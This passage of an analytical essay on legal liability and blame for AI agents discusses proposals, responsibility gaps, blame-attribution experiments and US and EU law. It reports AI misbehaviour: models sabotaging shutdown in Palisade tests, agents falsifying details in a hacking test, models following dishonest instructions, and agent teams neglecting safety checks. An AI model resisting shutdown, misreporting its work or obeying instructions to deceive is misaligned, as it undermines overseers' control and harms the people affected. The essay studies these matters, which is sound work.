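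Principals can't foresee everything an agent will do, but they can supervise it more closely than OpenAI and MJ Rathbun's operator did. OpenAI, which had not planned a raid on Hugging Face, let its hacking test go on after early warnings, and MJ Rathbun's operator barely supervised the agent. Someone who can't predict a particular act can still restrict the agent's permissions or decide not to use it, and liability gives them a reason to. Developers and deployers also have more control over an agent than Walmart has over its employees. Walmart doesn't form its employees' characters, while a developer trains the model and a deployer can take away an agent's tools in a moment. The limits of principals' foresight therefore show that liability for people will miss some harms, but not that it will miss most of them.

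The next premise is that AI agents respond to incentives. The argument is that a system pursuing a goal will change its approach when the consequences of that approach change, much as a coding agent tries another method when a tool is missing, and that this doesn't require consciousness. Arbel and colleagues have published an online simulation that shows how language models react to different legal penalties. They also cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more.

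These results are good evidence that a consequence described in the prompt can change what a model does. For the law to deter an agent, the agent must also have information about the penalty when it acts, there must be a real chance of detection, and the penalty must still affect the agent's goal by the time a court imposes it. In the story, the FBI arrives after three months, when no Qwens remain. Some agents may also respond to a penalty by concealing their conduct, much as some of OpenAI's agents falsified details during the hacking test. Human offenders hide things too, so this doesn't defeat the premise, but penalties without good detection could make agents harder to trace.

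The last premise is that a sanction works only if it reaches the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences, and only punishing both will work. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, depending on how their goals relate.

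This argument proves less than it seems to about the need to count, though its logic is hard to fault. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father. They also note that the law can hold a company responsible even if no one knows which employee did wrong. A penalty on a group can work if someone in the group can restrain the others. For AI agents, that someone may well be a human, such as a developer, because retraining a model changes every later copy, whichever instance caused the trouble.

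Even developers have to decide what counts as the agent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because a model might act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this reassures an agent only if the goals belong to the weights, and not if each conversation is a separate agent. They also read Palisade's "only copy" result as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. That may be right, but the added text also told the models that they would never run again, so the effect may have come from the stronger threat rather than the absence of copies.

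A sanction also needs something to take away, and today's agents own nothing. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. Without some such arrangement, a court could use thick identity to determine exactly which agent to fine but would have no way to collect the money.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin would put the duties on people instead. They start with a possible loophole in the many legal rules that depend on what the wrongdoer had in mind. For instance, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A program has no such state of mind, so a business might escape liability by using a program to make the statement.

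They would close the loophole with objective standards, which measure conduct rather than actual intentions. A court could treat the program as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people behind it had taken reasonable care. The law has good reasons to consider a person's state of mind before punishing speech, because people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things that others ought to hear. In their view, current programs have no liberty to protect and can't be silenced by fear.

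People could then be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, for careless training or supervision, and for hosting a program that poses foreseeable risks to others. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. The directory would thus owe the plumber as much care as if an employee had written Nora's post. The companies that made the model and the agent software would, like manufacturers, have duties to test, filter and warn, and a warning wouldn't excuse a bad design.

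Their defamation example only partly fits Nora's case. In it, a person asks a language model for information, reads the answer and decides whether to publish it, and so has a duty to check it first. Nora's user didn't see the post before it went up, which makes it harder to blame the employee for publishing it. But the directory's liability for what an agent does on its behalf doesn't depend on whether anyone read the text.

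The disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is mainly about whether pressure on people produces enough care, rather than whether AI systems have minds. Ayres and Balkin deny that current programs have intentions but would let courts ascribe intentions to them, and Arbel and colleagues say that their case doesn't depend on consciousness. If the directory, the agent builder and the model developer had all been reasonably careful and Nora had still defamed the plumber, he would get nothing under a negligence rule. Ayres and Balkin accept strict liability for AI where the law already imposes it on humans, which covers some of these cases but not all. A broader rule of strict liability for deployers could compensate him without anyone having to decide how many Noras there were, but it would also make the directory pay for errors that it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

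A plaintiff still needs someone to sue under either rule, so the duties that Ayres and Balkin describe would have been of little use to Shambaugh without the operator's name.

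## Many hands, and whether a named agent draws blame away from people

Suppose the plumber finds everyone behind Nora and writes to all of them. The model developer says it sells a general-purpose model and has never heard of the directory. The agent builder says customers choose their own permissions. The directory says it bought a reputable product, and the employee says she only asked for a licence check. Every reply could be true, which leaves the plumber knowing who was behind the post but not who should answer for it. All four can also point to Nora, the named agent that published the post.

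### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It is hard even in principle to say which officials are morally responsible for the result of a government's decisions, because so many contribute in so many ways. Thompson rejected two common solutions. Holding the person at the top responsible may blame someone who knew nothing about the decision, and holding the whole group responsible treats an official who objected like one who pushed the policy through. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Under this approach, an official isn't less responsible just because a colleague is responsible too.

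The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She later joined Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, to update her argument for machine learning. Nissenbaum had described four barriers that stop people from stepping forward to answer for harm done with computers:

- **Many hands.** Nobody at a software company makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate parts, often with outsiders' code, and the product depends on other programs and on hardware that may also fail.
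- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming that nobody can help.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Once people have blamed the computer, they look less hard at what humans did. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights in their software, while their licence terms deny responsibility for what it does.

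Machine learning adds to the problem of many hands, because different people may choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it. A company that builds on another company's model also inherits decisions it had no part in. Machine learning also makes the "bug" excuse more believable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses one, its developers can say it is performing as they promised. If the patient won't accept that as an excuse for missing this tumour, the developers can call the miss a bug. Either way, they avoid discussing who decided that 94% was good enough.

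The directory could defend Nora in the same way, by saying that language models sometimes confuse people with the same surname, or that this was a freak error. But someone at the directory let a program that makes such errors publish without review.

Cooper and colleagues think people can weaken these barriers, and cite research on algorithmic fairness as an example. Computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory results as bugs or as an unavoidable product of statistics, but many treated them as faults and developed training methods to correct them. Cooper and colleagues recommend standards of care and audits at each stage of development, so that investigators can trace a harm to the stage that caused it. They also favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Strict liability wouldn't identify which of the many hands was at fault, but the victim could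 be compensated without knowing.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In a many-hands case, somebody may well be to blame but hard to identify. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that changes its behaviour through experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and blaming either of them would then be unfair. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

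But the directory didn't need to predict this particular mix-up to stop Nora from publishing unchecked claims. In a related reply in 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that a harm done by an autonomous machine is either nobody's fault, like some ordinary accidents, or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, so no blame is missing in either case. They thought the real problem was machines that are riskier than they should be.

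Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no public body that has to answer for it, or nobody who sees preventing the harm as their job. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

Peter Königs went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He asked those who worry about gaps to specify when they occur and explain why they would be bad. He considered the fear that gaps have harmful consequences, and an objection from the ethics of war, and thought neither gave much reason for concern. His doubt about blame is reasonable. If an insurer has paid the plumber and the software no longer mixes up surnames, it isn't obvious that the plumber loses anything if nobody deserves blame. But he needed the payment and the repair,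 and he would have got neither if everyone had used the gap as a reason not to reply.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the system's reputation. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the early blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

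*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a customer who yells at the employee by the check-in kiosk after a flight is cancelled. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also judged users of misbehaving AI systems harshly, criticising them for not understanding the system's limits or not switching to another model, although some participants blamed the programmer. Companies may encourage such judgements. Cooper and colleagues cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of scapegoating the human user.

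The employee who typed the task is Nora's most likely crumple zone, since hers may be the only human name in the log. The directory could easily make her position worse by requiring her to approve every post. If Nora drafted three hundred posts a day, the employee couldn't check them properly, but there would be a record that she had approved each one.

### Two factories and a river

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, show how a responsibility gap can arise even when everyone knows who did what. They use a strict test, under which a party is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had a choice that would have guaranteed a better one, whatever anyone else did. They apply it to two factories, A and B, on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish. In each of the following cases, both factories dump all the pollutant they have and the fish die.

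| A has | B has | Timing | Could either have guaranteed that the fish lived? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | Both decide at once | A could, because B's 10 kg alone is harmless | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both decide at once | Either could, because the fish die only if both dump | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Both decide at once | Neither could | Nobody |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | A decides first and B knows A's choice | Neither could | Nobody for the deaths, but A for the gap |

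When both factories have 20 kg and decide at once, neither can guarantee that the fish survive by holding back, because the other may still dump enough to kill them. If both dump, neither is responsible on this test, although each dumped more than enough to kill the fish. The result is even stranger if only A dumps. A has then killed the fish by itself, but it isn't responsible, because when it chose, it couldn't be sure that holding back would save them.

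Now suppose A decides first and B sees what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have guaranteed that the fish lived. If A dumps, B can't save the fish, so B isn't responsible. A isn't responsible either, because B might still have dumped if A had held back. The fish can die in three ways (only A dumps, only B dumps, or both do), and somebody is now responsible in one of them, so putting the decisions in order removes only part of the gap.

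Jiang and Naumov deal with the other two by asking who could have prevented the gap. A couldn't guarantee that the fish would live, but by holding back it could have guaranteed that B would be responsible if they died. So A is responsible for nobody being responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the gap. An organisation that runs an agent without assigning anyone to watch it is in much the same position as a chair who never assigned a reviewer.

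With more parties, gaps can also occur at higher levels. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is responsible at level *n* or lower. Determining whether a given level is enough is, in general, computationally very hard, and it gets harder as the level rises.

The test measures the power to prevent a harm, which can be very different from fault. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov apply it to a crash that injured Naumov's uncle. The uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind ran into him. He could have avoided the crash by driving on, but the lorry driver could no longer have stopped in time, so the uncle is responsible under the test. Many people would want to know why the lorry was following too closely to stop, but the model starts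 too late to include that.

The starting point matters just as much for agents. Suppose that fifty copies of Nora publish the same false claim within a minute, and that any one of the posts would have been enough to cause the harm to the plumber. No single copy could have prevented that harm, so a model that contains only the copies has a gap. If the model begins with the directory's decision to let Nora publish, the gap disappears, because the directory could have prevented all the posts.

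### The diffusion argument

So far, nothing has depended on the agent having a name. The worry that a name makes matters worse rests on four premises:

1. An agent with its own name and account looks to people like an actor.
2. People blame actors for the harm they cause.
3. When people blame the agent, they blame the humans behind it less.
4. The agent can't bear the consequences of blame.

If all four premises are true, naming an agent moves blame from people who could pay, apologise or change their ways to something that can't. The last premise holds for today's agents, which own nothing and have no career to lose. The doubtful premise is that blaming the agent reduces the humans' blame. On Thompson's approach, this is false as a matter of ethics, since two parties can both be fully to blame. It could still be true of how people judge, or of a court that has to divide up 100% of the fault.

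In a direct test, two groups would read the same story about an agent that had a name in only one version. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, came closest, but gave the AI a personality as well as a name. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. One group read only about "the AI" or "the algorithm". The other read about Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. Both groups then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

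| Party | Average share, unnamed AI | Average share, "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI's share nearly doubled and the company's fell by about six points, as the diffusion argument predicts. Both shifts were about a third of a standard deviation, but they were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance, and not on the more usual two-sided test. Although Tony's description made it easier to blame the AI, participants still put almost 90% of the responsibility on humans and their organisations.

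In the other experiment, which had 163 participants, Joo gave a persona to an AI that either ranked people for Covid-19 vaccines or censored news. In the vaccine story, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. This time, participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. With the persona, the AI's average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, and the programmers' from 5.8 to 6.1, although these two increases may be due to chance. The only experimental sign that a persona protects the company therefore comes from the study in which participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday judgements, but less so about courts, which often have to divide blame that way.

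Wording alone seems to have little effect on blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a story about a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." that recommended a dangerous home cure. The chatbot had the same name in both versions, but one made it the grammatical subject ("Dr. A.I. made an error") and the other presented it as something the company had created. The 122 students gave it almost identical average responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale, 49.9 and 49.1. In a more elaborate statistical model, the active wording increased blame on the chatbot among students with little experience of AI, and reduced blame on the company. But the company's plain average was nearly three points higher with the active wording, so the evidence that such wording protects companies is weak.

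Blame can also move from one human to another. In an experiment with about 320 people, Epstein and colleagues described an art-making AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist itself. The second description led participants to give more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Each shift was roughly a third of a standard deviation. If the same happened with Nora, the directory would get less of the blame and the agent builder would get more. The two descriptions differed both in how humanlike the language was and in how independent the AI seemed, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which mattered.

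People may assign responsibility to an AI even if it has no persona. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants assigned some responsibility to an AI assistant even though most of them described it as a tool when asked afterwards.

### The agent's freedom and its parts

An agent's own decisions seem to affect blame far more than its persona does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes an AI that hacks bank accounts for its user. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average when the user had ordered the hacking, and at 50 when the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. The AI's average rating was 47 in the first case and 74 in the second. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read a legal decision in which an AI played a small, medium or large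 part. The human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 out of 7 when the AI's part was small to 3.9 when it was large, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

Neither result shows that people assigned blame unfairly. Someone who asks a program to make money is less to blame if it robs a bank than someone who orders the robbery, and the legal scenarios gave the human less authority as the AI's role grew. Neither study tested the effect of naming the agent. But deployers control how much freedom an agent has, and these ratings suggest that those who grant more freedom may receive less blame.

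Another comparison in the bank-hacking research is more relevant to identity. In one version, the AI that chose to hack was a single system. In another, it consisted of a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28 when the AI was split in two, although participants rated each party separately and could blame one more without blaming another less. There was no such drop when the user had ordered the hacking.

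This is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to give every subagent its own identity, because a log full of named subagents could make the person who started them look less important. But the two versions came from separate studies that each recruited their own participants, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one version or the other could settle this.

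Other evidence goes against the diffusion argument. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. When it was unclear who had caused a team's morally serious mistake, people held a human more responsible if the human's partner was an AI than if it was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the team. The paper suggests this is because people see an AI as more constrained, and therefore as a less plausible moral agent.

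This is compatible with Joo's findings, because the comparisons differ. Replacing a human colleague with an agent may concentrate blame on the humans who remain, while giving that agent a lively persona may take a little of the blame off the company. The directory's employee could therefore receive more of the blame, as the only human in the team, while her employer receives slightly less.

A closer tie between an agent and its user may not increase blame on the user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* tested something similar with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, comparing users of a standard language model with users of one trained on their own earlier writing. The personalised model generally brought users more credit for good results but didn't significantly change their blame for harmful ones, with a partial exception in China. However, training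 a model on someone's writing is very different from attaching their name to its acts. A better test for accountability would compare an agent labelled "Nora" with one labelled "Nora, operated by" followed by the name listed in the directory.

### When the agent can't take the blame

Since the law doesn't let an AI system bear fault, a jury that blames one has to assign that blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each. In one case, scammers used a cloned voice to stage a fake kidnapping. A woman's TikTok videos had made the cloning possible, and her husband hadn't checked the story. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. They then learned that they couldn't assign any fault to the AI, and divided it again among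 the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault. When they could no longer do so, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated. Some of the shift is arithmetic, since anyone who spreads the AI's share evenly over the remaining parties gives part of it to the victim. There was also no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning that an AI can't bear it, so some participants may just have changed their minds.

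Even so, the experiment shows another way the diffusion argument could prove right. A juror may at first see Nora as partly at fault and then, on learning that Nora can't be assigned fault, decide that the plumber should have complained to the message board sooner. Under the strictest American rules, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so the plumber could lose the whole claim even if the agent's name protected the directory only briefly.

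### How delegation changes what people do

All of these experiments are about judgements after a harm. If people expect an agent to take some of the blame, they may also behave worse beforehand. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Participants reported ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The others, out of 597 in all, had a program do the reporting and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

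- by writing an explicit rule for each roll, in which case about 75% were honest
- by choosing example data to train the program, in which case about 50% were honest
- by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", in which case about 15% were honest

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The comparison slightly overstates cheating with the dial, because any setting short of complete accuracy counted as cheating. But the main pattern held when the researchers measured cheating by the size of the false reports instead.

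The programs in these two studies had no personas, so the results bear only indirectly on identity. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. MJ Rathbun's operator gave instructions almost as vague as the dial, and could later deny having ordered the attack.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about reporting income for tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to declare, on average 83% versus 85%.

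When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. Newer models may refuse more often. If models do comply more readily than people, an organisation that replaces its staff with agents loses some employees who would have refused, whatever it calls the agents.

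### Diffusion among the agents themselves

Teams of agents can also neglect a problem that each agent might have dealt with alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the models had to choose how many cases to miss. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

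The teams' programs were usually less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. But the gap doesn't always grow with ability. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

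Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. The difference fell to about 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, although another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the behaviours had occurred. The same explanation worked less well on the news task.

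Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Making one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, though the effect varied between models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the finished program had to achieve, and added about 32 points.

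The experiment changed the agents' duties and powers but not their names, and it measured what the agents did rather than whom people blamed. So it is not evidence that calling an agent Nora makes it more careful, or that a human organisation would respond to the same remedy. But it fits the idea that responsibility works better when one party has both the job of preventing a harm and the power to do so. The directory could make one employee responsible for Nora's posts and give that employee the authority to stop Nora from publishing. Without that authority, the employee would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had no power to prevent.

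## Who answers under existing law

Anyone seeking compensation in court has to choose a defendant and a type of claim, then prove what that claim requires. The same mistake can have very different legal consequences under the main types of claim, as a hypothetical case shows.

An accountancy firm in California uses an AI agent for office work. A software vendor built the agent on an AI laboratory's model. One of the firm's clients, a baker, is selling her shop, and an employee tells the agent to send the baker's accounts to her lawyer. The agent takes the wrong address from an old email thread and sends a stranger the whole folder, including a note of the lowest price the baker would accept. The stranger shows the note to the buyer, and the shop sells for $60,000 less than it otherwise would have.

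The email came from the firm's address and was signed "Avery, Client Services", so the baker knows who sent it, but she doesn't know whether the firm, the vendor, the laboratory or the employee has to compensate her for her loss.

### Contract

Her easiest claim is against the firm, for breach of contract. She must prove that the firm promised to keep her papers confidential, that it broke the promise, and that her loss was a foreseeable result, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A business that promises confidentiality is still bound by that promise when it hands the work to another person or a program. The firm will probably pay, unless its terms of engagement cap what it owes.

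The baker has no contract with the vendor or the laboratory. The firm can try to recover its money from the vendor, and the vendor from the laboratory, but their contracts may prevent it. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants stricter AI laws, complains that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. If the vendor's terms capped its liability at one year's fees, $3,000, the firm would bear $57,000 of the loss even if the vendor's software caused the whole mistake.

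An agent identifier would add nothing to the baker's claim, because she already knows who made the promise.

### Negligence

The baker could sue any of the companies in negligence, because that claim doesn't depend on a contract. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused a loss the law compensates.

The firm is again the most likely to pay. Accountants owe their clients a duty of care, and it is obviously risky to let software email confidential files to outsiders without anyone checking the address. The firm would have a better defence if it had tested the agent and required approval for every new recipient.

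The vendor and the laboratory can object that the baker lost only money. American courts are often reluctant to make strangers pay for purely financial losses, partly because one mistake could lead to almost endless claims. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. A misaddressed email probably wouldn't qualify, but a threat by the agent to publish the baker's file might.

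Carelessness is also harder to prove when the baker can't see the company's work. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), expects that people who sue AI makers will generally have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine", like the one in product liability. If a model was clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong. The baker's leak fits this proposal better, since people don't expect office software to send a client's secrets to a stranger.

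Like the plumber, the baker can't recover damages for negligence if everyone took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

An identifier for the running copy could help her prove this claim by leading her to the right log. If the vendor's records showed that the same version had misaddressed emails before, she could argue that the vendor should have fixed it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted that people harmed through AI can struggle to prove an AI system was responsible, or even to realise it. American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant records once a lawsuit has begun, but that doesn't help if the records were never made.

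### Why an AI agent is not an "agent" in law

If the employee had carelessly emailed the folder herself, the firm would almost certainly have to pay under the rule of vicarious liability, however well it had trained her. The baker would need to prove only that the employee was careless and was doing her job at the time.

The same rule doesn't straightforwardly cover software, because an AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship between persons in which one agrees to act on another's behalf, under the other's control and with a duty of loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

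Vicarious liability also requires somebody else to have done wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two solutions. Under the "Actual Approach", which the Institute's researchers have proposed, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Under the "Fictive Approach", an agent would count as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The Fictive Approach would be enough for the baker, because the court could make the firm pay if a human clerk who sent that email would have been careless.

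Without such a rule, a careful firm is liable for a clerk's mistake but perhaps not for the same mistake by software, unless it promised confidentiality in a contract. That gives firms an incentive to replace clerks with software, which the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. This is a proposal for what the law should be, and courts would have to change or stretch the existing definition in the *Restatement* to adopt it.

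Contract law is already close to his position. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a binding contract even if no human looked at the deal. If the firm's agent had ordered a new printer, the firm would probably have to pay for it. The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want.

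For this kind of claim, the identifier needs to tie the agent to its principal. If a fraudster had run "Avery" from a lookalike address, the firm could fairly say that the agent wasn't acting for it. A credential issued by the firm would usually be enough to show that the agent was. In the baker's case, the firm's email address already shows this.

### Rules against blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal rejected an argument similar to a firm claiming that its agent acted alone. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later, and the airline then refused the discount. Schneier quotes the airline's defence as being that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but those words are the tribunal's paraphrase of what the airline's argument amounted to.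 The tribunal found that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

The decision is famous but has limited legal weight. It came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts, and the damages were about 650 Canadian dollars. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care. It didn't hold that a company must pay for every mistake its chatbot makes.

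In June 2026 a German court likewise held Google liable for false summaries that AI wrote for its search results. According to Schneier, the court called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google couldn't defend itself by arguing that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. A warning that AI makes mistakes would help the baker even less, because she never saw the agent's email before it went out.

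A California statute, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature explains that defendants can sometimes escape liability when an independent cause intervened between their conduct and the harm, and that without the statute they might have presented the AI's own decision as that cause.

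AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The baker's firm can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that another company was more at fault. The ban may be easy to get round, because evidence that the agent chose the address by itself could also support the argument that no reasonable firm would have expected that choice. The statute will probably matter most when a defendant has no evidence of care and could only blame the agent.

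Air Canada and Google each offered the software to the public under their own names. Their cases confirm that a deployer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its program, but they don't settle how a deployer should share the cost with a separate company that built the program.

### Product liability

A victim can sometimes sue the maker of a defective product without having a contract with the maker or proving carelessness. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The baker would have to prove that the agent was defective when the vendor supplied it and that the defect caused her loss. For a design defect, many courts also expect evidence that a safer design was feasible. She might point to a setting that holds every email to a new address until a human approves it.

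She would first have to persuade the court that an AI agent is a product, since product liability traditionally applied to physical goods. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports a shift in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over a boy's suicide. The court let a product claim go ahead against the developer of a chatbot app, without deciding whether the developer must pay. It treated the app as a product because the claim concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

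Even then, the baker would probably lose, because product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, and she lost money. If the agent had instead run the ovens in her shop and started a fire, the vendor would be the most likely to pay, perhaps together with the laboratory if the defect was in the model.

In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that a particular product was defective. An identifier for the software version would help, because the maker may have changed the model or its instructions several times since the accident.

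### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, so the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

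If the baker and her accountants were in Lyon, the new directive still wouldn't help her recover the $60,000. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy aren't enough. She would have a better claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the leaked file contained personal data about her. The firm would have to compensate her for any damage its breach of the GDPR caused, unless it proved it was in no way responsible.

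The directive would help the baker if the agent had instead deleted her only copies of some family photographs, which she had left in the firm's shared folder, while tidying up. The vendor, as manufacturer, would be liable if its agent was defective, and so would the laboratory if the defect lay in its model. The firm wouldn't normally be liable under the directive for using the product, but the baker could still bring other claims against it.

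She would need to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

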